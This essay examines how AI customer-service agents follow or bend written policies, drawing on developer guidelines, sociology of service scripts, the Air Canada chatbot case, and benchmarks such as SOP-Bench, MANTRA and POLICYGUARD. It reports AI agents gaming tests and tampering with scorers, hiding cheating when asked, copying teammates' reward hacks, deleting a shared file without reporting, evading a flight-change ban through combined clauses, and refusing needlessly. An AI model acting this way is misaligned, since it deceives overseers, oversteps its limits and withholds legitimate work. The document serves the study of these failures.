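An airline's policy adds to more general instructions from the company that made the model. Anthropic sets out its own in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a new argument.

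Askell and colleagues give two main reasons. They compare Claude to an experienced professional, whom an employer would trust to use judgment rather than follow a rigid checklist. They also think that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour elsewhere. A model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does not help the person, might start protecting itself at the user's expense in general. They present this as their current understanding, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

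The document still includes a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for them. The law professor Yuval Shany notes that many parts of it offer broad principles instead of clear rules (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). But he finds that its definitions, examples and ranked priorities make it detailed enough to help outsiders hold the company to account.

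OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) argues for putting more in writing. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits lie, so people outside the company could not debate them. A model also rarely has full information about a user's situation, and specific guidance makes its behaviour more uniform across similar requests. The post argues that a clear framework matters more as models become more capable and autonomous, because ambiguity then does more harm. It compares the Spec to a constitution and the case law that interprets it.

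In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. This seems a modest move towards Anthropic's position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that most of the guidance OpenAI retired concerned style. The company kept its firm safety boundaries. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most other rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

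The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the Spec line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He finds them similar in philosophy and practice, and thinks the Spec still consists of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's document emphasises character. He quotes a passage that describes two ways an agent with a written policy can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases their writers "did not fully anticipate". One that "privately decides" what somebody really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Under the Spec, the model should raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

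Mowshowitz also mentions a new note that the model should not get around a prohibition through indirect action. The note seems to fit the airline case, but to apply it the agent would still need to know the purpose of the ban. Upgrading a passenger to change a flight evades the ban if the airline wanted to stop such changes, but it is an ordinary purchase if the airline only wanted to be paid for them.

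Both companies therefore set a few fixed limits and leave much else to the model's judgment, and both warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but they do not show that a model trained mainly on values handles an unclear policy better than one trained mainly on rules.

### When a firm rule is better

Anthropic prefers judgment to rules, but its document lists conditions that favour a firm rule. One is that mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check what the model will do. A rule like the uranium limit at Tokaimura is worth having even though it will sometimes forbid a harmless action.

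Firm rules also make sense when the agent's judgment is not reliable enough. Poor judgment is most dangerous when the agent's mistakes look reasonable, because a reviewer who reads only its explanation may agree with it. A rule lets the reviewer check the action against the text. For instance, ordinary software can find every refund above $200 that was made without approval, but someone would have to read each case to enforce a ban on "unreasonable" refunds.

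The remaining condition is that people would exploit a flexible policy. Suppose an airline told its agent to let passengers change any ticket in cases of real distress. Customers would soon learn that mentioning a death in the family works, and the agent could not tell who was lying. Honest passengers who didn't talk about their troubles would do worse than liars who made them up. The airline could instead allow one free change to anyone who sends in a death certificate. That rule would wrongly exclude a passenger whose mother is dying, but people would gain less by inventing a story.

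A company can also start with a standard and turn it into rules as cases come in, much as courts do through precedent. When the agent meets a case that the policy does not settle, it asks a supervisor, and somebody adds the answer and the reason for it to the policy. The next passenger with the same request gets the same answer. The company needs a supervisor's judgment only in new cases, and it does not have to imagine every awkward case in advance. But somebody has to edit the additions as well as collect them, because even a clear clause can combine with others in ways nobody intended, as when an agent used the clause allowing cabin upgrades together with the rule on changing flights.

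## Scripts in service work and in customer-service agents

A policy sets out what staff may do for a customer. Many companies also write a script for what staff should say and sometimes how they should stand or smile. Sociologists studied these scripts long before companies used language models to talk to customers.

The sociologist Robin Leidner, in *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), compared two American companies that relied on scripts. She attended Hamburger University, where McDonald's trains restaurant managers to standardise every aspect of its service and products. She also learned to sell life insurance at Combined Insurance, where trainers coached her on exactly what to say and when to make eye contact, and had trainees chant "I feel happy! I feel terrific!" to build a positive attitude.

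### What the two scripts fixed

Counter workers at McDonald's follow the Six Steps, which run from greeting the customer to thanking them and inviting them back. Leidner, quoted in Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk*, observes that the corporation has decided in advance how the crew should do almost every task. Workers still choose their tone of voice and whether to chat when nobody is waiting.

Combined could not control the work as closely as McDonald's, which mostly tried to leave its workers nothing to decide. Combined's agents visited prospects alone, and a prospect could interrupt, object or shut the door. The script supplied the sales pitch and answers to common objections, but the agent had to judge when to use each answer. Leidner argues that Combined therefore tried to change the agents, so that they would make the decisions the company wanted in situations the script did not cover.

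Many of Combined's agents liked the script because it helped them sell and keep control of a conversation with a reluctant stranger. Some McDonald's workers also welcomed the routine. It was quick to learn, and workers had less reason to take a rude reply personally when they were reciting the company's lines. McDonald's customers got fast service and knew what to expect, but people who wanted to turn away an insurance agent at the door had less reason to like the script. Dollars & Sense argues that organising service work this way also leads to alienation, exhaustion, stress and very high quit rates, and that more humane methods can be equally effective.

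Companies also script feelings. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines, whose trainers taught them to think of the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as their guests. She called the effort to produce the required feeling "emotional labor". An attendant can put on a smile, which Hochschild called surface acting, or try to feel the warmth, which she called deep acting. Combined asked for deep acting with its chant. Hochschild thought that people who managed their feelings for a wage risked losing touch with them.

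### Why a conversation is hard to script

A factory can reject a steel sheet of the wrong thickness, but a service company has to work with whatever customers it gets. They supply half of the conversation and have not read the script. Regular McDonald's customers have learned to queue, order by the name on the menu and pay before eating. An insurance prospect has not learned a similar routine and may ask about the price before the agent reaches that page of the script.

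Workers adapt the script when it does not fit the call. Suppose a woman phones her bank to close the account of her father, who has just died. The script opens with a cheerful greeting and later offers a credit card. The worker can reword the greeting and skip the offer. The worker can also refund a late fee after the refund deadline, or transfer the call to a colleague who handles bereavement.

A worker can reword or skip lines of the script without approval because this changes only what the customer hears, though a supervisor who is listening may mark her down. A refund spends the bank's money, so she needs either the authority to give it or a supervisor who will overlook it. Transferring the customer helps only if the colleague knows more or has more authority than she does.

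Robert Sutton and Anat Rafaeli (1988) studied a simple script in 576 convenience stores, where clerks were supposed to greet customers, smile, make eye contact and say thank you. They expected friendlier stores to sell more but found that they sold slightly less, although this does not show that friendliness reduces sales. After spending time in some of the stores, they concluded that busy stores had long queues, where clerks dropped the pleasantries and customers mainly wanted to get out. This suggests that clerks skipped the script for a sensible reason, which a manager who only counted smiles would have missed.

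A scripted line can help when customers do not know what they may ask for. In three field experiments at a Chinese fast-food restaurant, Janet Schwartz and colleagues (2012) had servers ask customers whether they wanted a smaller portion of a starchy side dish, but did not script the rest of the conversation. Between 14% and 33% accepted, whether or not they got a 25-cent discount, and on average their meals contained over 200 fewer calories.

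### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

In customer service, wrong wording can cost a company money. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate within a week.

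Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the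 lawyer Barry Sookman regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The Air Canada case is good evidence that a company has to answer for what its chatbot tells customers. It is weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and an employee may have typed the wrong answer into an ordinary program. Even so, people often cite the case as an example of AI inventing a rule. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, writes that the chatbot "made up a refund policy".

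The chatbot described the policy wrongly but made no decisions itself. Staff then applied the real policy strictly to a customer whom their own website had misled. A clerk who realised that she had given the same wrong advice at a counter might have asked a supervisor for an exception.

### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Ivanova reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it that year and called it "basically a filter to get to customer support". He found that it recited the company's documents without inventing answers and quickly passed him to a person.

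In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had lowered quality by giving cost too much weight, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski insisted that the AI was getting more of the work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, although many reports treated the change as the end of the experiment.

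Klarna's later figures support him on volume. By the third quarter of 2025, the company said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive (2025) reported. Spending on customer service and operations still rose 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active users rose 32%, so Klarna was spending about 10% less per user. This fits the claim that the chatbot saved money, although other changes could have had the same effect.

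Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and could not handle more complicated questions. She added that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski disputes the layoffs. CX Dive reported that he said in an early 2026 interview that Klarna had only stopped using outsourced agents, and that their employers had moved them to other work. Either way, Klarna lost people who had learned which answers did not satisfy its customers.

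In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot answers easy questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while people provide a "VIP experience". Klarna recruits some of these people from its own customers and lets them choose when to work. The interviewer objected that human agents are often poorly prepared for such a role, according to CX Foundation (2026). Siemiatkowski replied that customers already understand the service. But they know it as users, and would still have to learn when the company makes exceptions.

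EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant* (2026) reported that Klarna opened a separate assistant to a small group of early users on 17 November 2026. It helps with shopping, returns and bookings. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), it can also buy a product for the user, so it takes actions that a support chatbot answering payment questions does not.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls, but it later reversed the decision. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, ITPro reported. The union said calls were rising and pointed to requests for overtime, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45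 customer service roles*.

In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. It conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (quoted in Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The staff could stay, move to other jobs or leave voluntarily. The bank had misjudged how much work remained for people, a common result of planning from work-as-imagined.

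The bank kept and extended the technology. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that handles more than two million conversations a month. A central agent identifies what the customer wants and chooses a route. A chatbot answers simple questions. For questions about public information, the system retrieves current documents and writes an answer from them. Regulated matters, such as fraud disputes, follow a defined path. If the customer's language suggests that they are vulnerable, the system passes them to a specialist with a summary of the conversation.

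In July 2026 the bank planned to extend the central agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that in November a parliamentary inquiry called the heads of Australia's four largest banks to answer questions about job cuts linked to AI and offshoring.

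### What the companies' figures measure

Commonwealth Bank reported that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were "resolved end to end within the messaging channel". The AI may not have resolved all of these alone, because staff can also reply by message. Tarre's report also doesn't explain what counts as resolved. If a customer gives up and phones the next day, a system that tracks only messages could count the conversation as resolved.

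Repeat contact is a better test if the company counts it across every channel. Klarna told CX Dive in May 2025 that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since it launched its chatbot, which then handled two-thirds of enquiries. It also reported that response times had improved by 82%. The fall in repeat issues is the more useful figure, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many there were before the launch.

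Klarna also claims that customers are as satisfied with the chatbot as with a human agent. That can be true even if service has got worse, because the chatbot gets the easy questions. Suppose two-thirds of questions are easy, and human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 80% of those with hard ones. If a chatbot takes over the easy questions and satisfies 80% of those customers, it scores the same as the human agents, but overall satisfaction falls from about 87% to 80%. To compare them fairly, Klarna would have to assign similar questions to each at random.

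AI can also speed up the work of human staff. At L'Oréal, an adviser who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and can now type a request instead. This saves time even if the adviser, not the AI, decides who deserves a discount. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that such tools cut case-handling time by 64%.

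The companies reported all these figures, and they have an interest in good results. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI can handle a large volume of simple requests, but they provide little evidence about how it handles customers whose cases the policy does not fit.

### Free wording and fixed decisions

A language model can reword a greeting or leave out an unsuitable offer far more easily than a clerk whose supervisor is listening for the exact lines. If the bereaved daughter wrote to a modern agent, it would probably not greet her cheerfully. Orosz's test is a partial counterexample, because Klarna's chatbot recited documents in 2024, but Klarna may have wanted that to prevent invented answers.

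The rigidity now lies mostly in limits on what the agent may decide. CommBank (2026) states that Companion, an assistant it began testing in its app in May, does not make decisions on customers' behalf or give financial advice on regulated products. These limits are sensible for a bank, but they mean that an agent of this kind can make only two of the worker's repairs, rewording and skipping, and cannot bend a refund rule. It can transfer the customer to a person, but this only lengthens the wait if that person has to apply the same rule.

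Fluent wording can make this worse. An agent that has no power to refund anything but writes "I'll make sure we put this right" to a grieving customer raises a hope that the company may not fulfil. After Moffatt, the company may also have to compensate the customer. Limiting an agent's authority does not always work either, since agents at the simulated airline desk found ways round a ban on changing flights.

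Companies could therefore reverse the usual script by leaving greetings and sympathy to the model and fixing the exact words for prices, deadlines and refund terms, where slightly different phrasing can change what the customer is owed. Someone would still have to check the fixed text, because a fixed sentence can be wrong too, as Air Canada's may have been.

A company could also give the agent a little authority to make exceptions. Suppose a conversation with an employee costs the company $8 and a customer disputes a $5 fee. Transferring the customer costs more than refunding the fee, even if the complaint has no merit. Customers would soon learn to complain, so the company might allow one such refund per customer per year and have ordinary software enforce the limit. Requests for a larger or second refund would go to a person with the power to grant them.

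## Do AI agents follow procedures literally or improvise?

A company that lets an AI agent refund a $5 fee relies on it to use that freedom sensibly. The agent should not apply a policy literally where the wording plainly does not fit, or invent exceptions nobody allowed. How well it does this depends partly on what it knows about the work.

The language model behind an agent is trained on far more than manuals, including customers' complaints, court judgments, accident reports and forums where nurses and mechanics swap advice. A current model can explain why a pilot might answer "checked" without looking, or why a nurse might scan a sticker instead of a wristband. However, people write about work mostly when it has gone wrong, when it annoys them or when they have to account for it, so the text is closer to what Shorrock calls work-as-disclosed than to work-as-done.

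The agent lacks experience of how the particular workplace operates. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the patient registration procedure of a university health centre in Texas. One step tells staff to verify a patient's insurance three to seven days before the appointment, and a later step tells them to verify it before check-in. Neither step explains how to verify it or why there are two checks. The researchers think this would confuse a language model more than it would confuse experienced staff.

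A current model could probably work out why the centre checks a patient's insurance twice, since cover can lapse between the first check and the visit. But if staff phoned one insurer because its website was always a week out of date, the model would not know unless somebody told it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a developer guide to writing instructions for Claude, compares the model to a brilliant new employee who does not know the company's norms and workflows.

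Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) compares the instructions to a map and the place where the work happens to the territory. Where the two differ, the model has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. General knowledge probably improves these guesses but can also mislead. An agent that has read about airlines bending their rules after a death in the family may assume that the airline it works for does too.

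### Four different errors

Suppose the health centre puts an agent in charge of registration. The procedure also tells staff to ask new patients to arrive 30 minutes early for paperwork. One new patient has already filled in every form online, but the agent still tells her to come early. This is literalism, because the early arrival was only for the paperwork.

Another patient phones on Monday for an appointment on Tuesday. The agent turns him away because it is too late to verify his insurance three days ahead. The refusal is needless, since the procedure does not forbid short-notice appointments and the agent could check his insurance immediately. Literalism often leads to needless refusals, but an agent can also refuse out of general caution when no rule is involved.

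For a third patient, the agent copies the insurance details from last year's form and marks them as verified, skipping the required step of contacting the insurer.

For a fourth patient, the insurer's system is down, so the agent emails her employer to ask whether she is still covered. This is unsanctioned improvisation, and her employer now knows that she is seeing a doctor.

Human clerks make all of these errors too. It is useful to distinguish the errors because they need different remedies. Explaining what the early arrival is for could stop the agent from asking for it needlessly. But an explanation might not help if the agent already knows why the insurance check matters and skips it to finish sooner.

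### What a score for the final result hides

Many agent tests compare the records at the end of a task with the records the designers expected. That comparison would miss most of the errors at the registration desk.

| Error | Final record | List of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Literalism: needless early arrival | Looks right | Looks right |
| Needless refusal: no appointment | Wrong | Booking is missing |
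| Skipped step: insurance not checked | Right unless the cover has lapsed | Check is missing |
| Unsanctioned improvisation: email to employer | Right if the employer's answer is right | Shows an unexpected email |

If insurance has lapsed for one patient in 50, an agent that never checks it will still make the right entry for the other 49. To catch the skipped check, a test would need many patients, or a few whose insurance the testers had deliberately set as lapsed.

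A single score can also make different agents look alike. Suppose one agent handles 90 of 100 registrations properly and needlessly refuses ten. Another handles 60 properly, skips the insurance check for 30 patients who happen to be covered, and refuses ten. Both score 90%, but the second is far more dangerous. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls results like those 30 "corrupt success," because the agent reaches the expected outcome but breaks the procedure.

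*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, gives one accuracy figure for each combination of a model and the software around it. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, share first place at 56%. The figure does not distinguish between refusing too much, skipping steps and calling the wrong tool. The leaderboard's operators have paused adding new models while they work on measuring agents' reliability.

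### Tests built from written procedures

Nandi and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built SOP-Bench from 1,811 tasks in ten fields, including aircraft inspection, dangerous goods and customer support. A language model wrote the procedures, data and tools from short descriptions of each job, and human experts checked the results. The researchers then mixed irrelevant background and outdated alternatives into the procedures, and gave some agents extra tools that resembled the right ones.

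The tests covered two common agent designs. One simply calls tools and completed 27% of the tasks on average. The other, known as ReAct, writes out its reasoning between calls and completed 48%. When the agents had far more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time.

These results date from June 2025 and are too old to describe the agents that companies use now. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better at the simulated airline desk, although the tasks there are different. The older scores are also weak evidence of how agents treat rules, because an agent that calls the wrong tool by mistake is neither following the procedure literally nor improvising.

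SOP-Bench's experts made sure that each case had one unambiguous answer under the written procedure. This makes the grading fair but excludes cases in which experienced staff would rightly depart from the procedure, another limit that better models will not remove. The test therefore measures how well an agent carries out work-as-imagined.

SOPBench, a separate test by Li and colleagues (2025) with almost the same name, covers customer service. Its rules are written in both prose and code, so software can check whether the agent took the required steps before acting.

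In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) also check the steps, and they generate the checks automatically. Their benchmark has 285 tasks in six fields, and their method can handle manuals of more than 50 pages. They argue that the final records cannot show whether an agent followed the right procedure, and that a language model acting as judge gives inconsistent verdicts.

One example is a manual for buying office hardware. If the monitor that an employee wants is in stock, the agent fails the task if it creates a purchase order at any point. It must also check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor from the warehouse. Different sequences of calls can pass as long as they meet every requirement.

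A language model writes these checks, so some will be wrong. To catch the mistakes, MANTRA has a model independently write a second version of the rules, describing which actions the manual permits in each situation. A solver, a program that searches for cases meeting a set of logical conditions, then looks for sequences of tool calls that one version allows and the other forbids.

Suppose the checks left out the ban on purchase orders. The solver could find a sequence in which the agent fetches a monitor from the warehouse and also orders a new one. That sequence would pass the checks but break the second version of the rules. The software would then try to repair the mismatch and ask a person only if the repair failed.

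The comparison can catch a slip in either version, but not a misreading that both share. A shared misreading could easily happen, since language models produce both versions from the same text.

Checks on tool calls are good at finding skipped steps and forbidden actions. They are much less useful for finding literalism, because an agent that obeys a pointless instruction passes and one that sensibly ignores it may fail. A test for literalism needs tasks in which following the instructions word for word is wrong, and someone who knows the work has to write them.

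### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers' advice on how to instruct their models also describes the models' habits. Anthropic's advice has changed direction more than once. In 2025 it told customers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, so anyone who wanted work that went "above and beyond" might have to ask for it. But according to Anthropic, two later models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, tended to do too much, creating extra files and adding flexibility that nobody had requested. Without guidance, Opus 4.6 might also delete files or post to outside services.

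Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 took instructions literally, while earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Instructions written for the earlier models could therefore produce unexpected results with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same behavior in the next version. If a developer asks for a format in one section, the model does not apply it to other sections unless the instruction covers them. The model is most literal when its "effort" setting is low, which saves time and money by limiting how much it thinks. Anthropic also lists advantages, including that a literal model behaves predictably when its instructions are written carefully.

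Following instructions literally can do harm in automated code review. Many developers had told their models to report only serious bugs. Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the minor bugs, but leave them out because of that instruction. Suppose a program has five serious bugs and 15 minor ones. An older model finds ten and reports eight, while Opus 4.8 finds 16 and reports only the five serious ones. A developer who counts reported bugs would conclude that Opus 4.8 is worse at finding them.

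The instruction to report only serious bugs had been partly a mock rule, because earlier models did not fully follow it. Developers may have relied on the extra reports without realising. When a newer model followed the instruction more closely, the same wording had new effects, as the old rules at the gypsum plant did when Peele began to enforce them. Anthropic's remedy is to have the model report every bug it finds with an estimate of its severity, and to filter the list afterwards.

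Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a model that occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code as a precaution. Deep into a long session, it may also occasionally stop to ask permission when it already has what it needs to continue. Anthropic suggests a separate instruction for each behavior. One tells the model to report its findings and stop when a user is only describing a problem. The other tells it to proceed without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the original request.

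Anthropic's current overview lists "approvals" and "caution that builds up" among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models, and "initiative and scope" among the differences for Sonnet 5.5. It still lists literal instruction following for Sonnet 5. The overview mainly records what changed between versions, so a model may have kept a behavior that its entry doesn't mention.

The guides are credible evidence that these habits exist, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own products. But they mostly use words such as "can" and "occasionally" and rarely give rates, so it is hard to tell from them how common the habits are.

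### How an instruction against one error can cause another

Anthropic recommends standard instructions for agents that handle money. Under these instructions, the agent must never send a payment itself, even if a person claims to have approved it, and must instead prepare a request for someone to release. The agent may report a check as done only if an earlier tool result showed that it was. This rule is meant to prevent false entries like the one the registration agent made.

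The block is a precaution against improvisation, but for some agents its ban on payments would stop the approval process. If an agent's only payment tool holds each payment until a person approves it, the agent must call that tool before anyone can see the request. An agent that obeys the ban never calls the tool, so it refuses needlessly and no request reaches the person. Anthropic warns developers about this and advises them either to add a separate tool for requests or to remove two sentences from the block.

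Anthropic also advises developers to explain their instructions. Its example is a ban on ellipses, which it improves by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Given only the ban, a model may use other symbols that the engine can't pronounce. With the explanation, it can avoid those too and infer that the ban has no purpose in a document that nobody will read aloud.

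Xerox's technicians made much the same point about the tests in their decision trees. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests stating the larger task, who it is for and what they need the result for. It reports that the model tends to perform better with this information, but gives no measurements. It also warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse.

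Giving an agent the reason for a rule can also encourage it to decide that the rule does not apply. The instruction should therefore state what to do when the reason and the wording conflict. For the health centre, it might read: "Verify insurance three to seven days ahead, so that a patient whose cover has lapsed finds out before travelling. If the appointment is sooner, verify it immediately. If you cannot reach the insurer, leave the entry blank and tell the front desk." This covers the patient who phones on Monday and gives the agent no reason to email an employer.

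### How often agents cheat

The broadest recent comparison of agents that break rules is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the software that scored the agent, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

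| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise. Faisal gives a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small gaps near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers, so it has some interest in staying on good terms with them.

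An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 gets the same 4% score as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario needs the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes.

Cheating in this sense covers much of what the registration agent did wrong. Crossing a boundary is improvising without permission, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose can be a case of following instructions too literally. The agent that cleared the storage area did free up space, so in the narrowest sense it did as it was asked. A low cheating score doesn't show that an agent gets the work done, however, because an agent that refused every task would presumably score 0%.

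The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked, so a manager cannot find skipped steps just by asking an agent whether it followed the procedure.

Users also complain about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified 43.4% of them as "overeagerness" and 17.2% as destructive actions, with some reports in both groups. Nobody has verified the reports. They are also not evidence that overeagerness is more common than literalism, since a user who finds a deleted folder is much more likely to post about it than one whose agent followed a clumsy instruction exactly.

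### Is it the model, the training or the instructions?

Gray Swan ran the models through the same set of scenarios, so most of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% must come from differences between the models. Training is the most likely cause. Anthropic attributes the precision of its Claude 4 models to training, and customers' existing instructions produced different behaviour when they moved to Opus 4.7. These habits can change as a company releases new models. Anthropic's went from overeager to literal within a few versions.

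Instructions also have a large effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that stricter instructions cut cheating on security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models. Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. At the simulated airline desk, the agent stopped using loopholes when the ban was worded more explicitly and included its purpose.

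The software around the model matters too. On the Princeton leaderboard, the same version of o4-mini scores 56% in one entry and 18% in another. That difference is larger than most differences between models, although the leaderboard lists only models from August 2025 or earlier.

Agents also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

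The habit carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The same models cheated at different rates depending on what they had seen, so a model's score when tested alone may badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team. Newcomers at the aircraft factory learned to use the forbidden tap in a similar way, although a foreman taught them.

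There is enough evidence to conclude that AI agents are neither literalists nor improvisers by nature. Fable 5 both oversteps and asks when it doesn't need to, and Opus 4.5 combined literal readings of two clauses to make a flight change that its policy was meant to prevent. These errors can share a cause, because an agent that doesn't know what a rule's writer wanted has to guess. It may rely on the wording in one case and on its general knowledge in the next, and be wrong both times.

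If so, developers face the same choice as the managers in Dekker's double bind. Telling an agent never to act without permission puts pressure on it, which should reduce improvisation but increase needless refusals. Explaining a rule, or describing how the staff usually handle an awkward case, gives the agent better information and could reduce both errors. This is plausible and fits Anthropic's advice, but testing it directly would require counting both errors in the same agent.

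Such a test could use pairs of cases for each rule. For the insurance rule, one case would be the patient who phones on Monday. The agent should check that patient's insurance immediately and book the appointment for Tuesday. In the other case, the agent cannot reach the insurer and should leave the entry blank. Researchers would run both cases with the rule alone, with a stricter version, and with the reason for the rule added. If the stricter version prevented false entries but turned away more patients like the first, it would only replace one error with another.

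## Software that forces an agent to follow the procedure

An agent can ignore even a strict instruction, because the instruction is only text in its input. Developers can instead build the procedure into software that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks actions that break the rules. Three designs from 2026 do this, and a single refund request shows how they differ.

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants $50 back for a faulty kettle. The shop's policy requires the agent to find the customer's account, check that the order has arrived, and send the refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Before issuing the refund, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The agent finds the account and the order, then tries to issue the refund without asking for confirmation.

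### A second model that checks each action

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second language model, called a verifier, between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to change a record, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the action. In the kettle case, it would find no confirmation, block the refund and tell the agent to list the details and ask the customer to confirm them. Once the customer agreed, the agent could try again.

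The verifier needs to see the conversation because many rules concern what people have said. By the researchers' count, 29 of the 43 requirements in the simulated airline's policy depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. They also tested a verifier that had the policy but no checklist. Agents completed 26% of their attempts at tasks that required a permitted change when this verifier could see the conversation, and none of 104 attempts when it could not.

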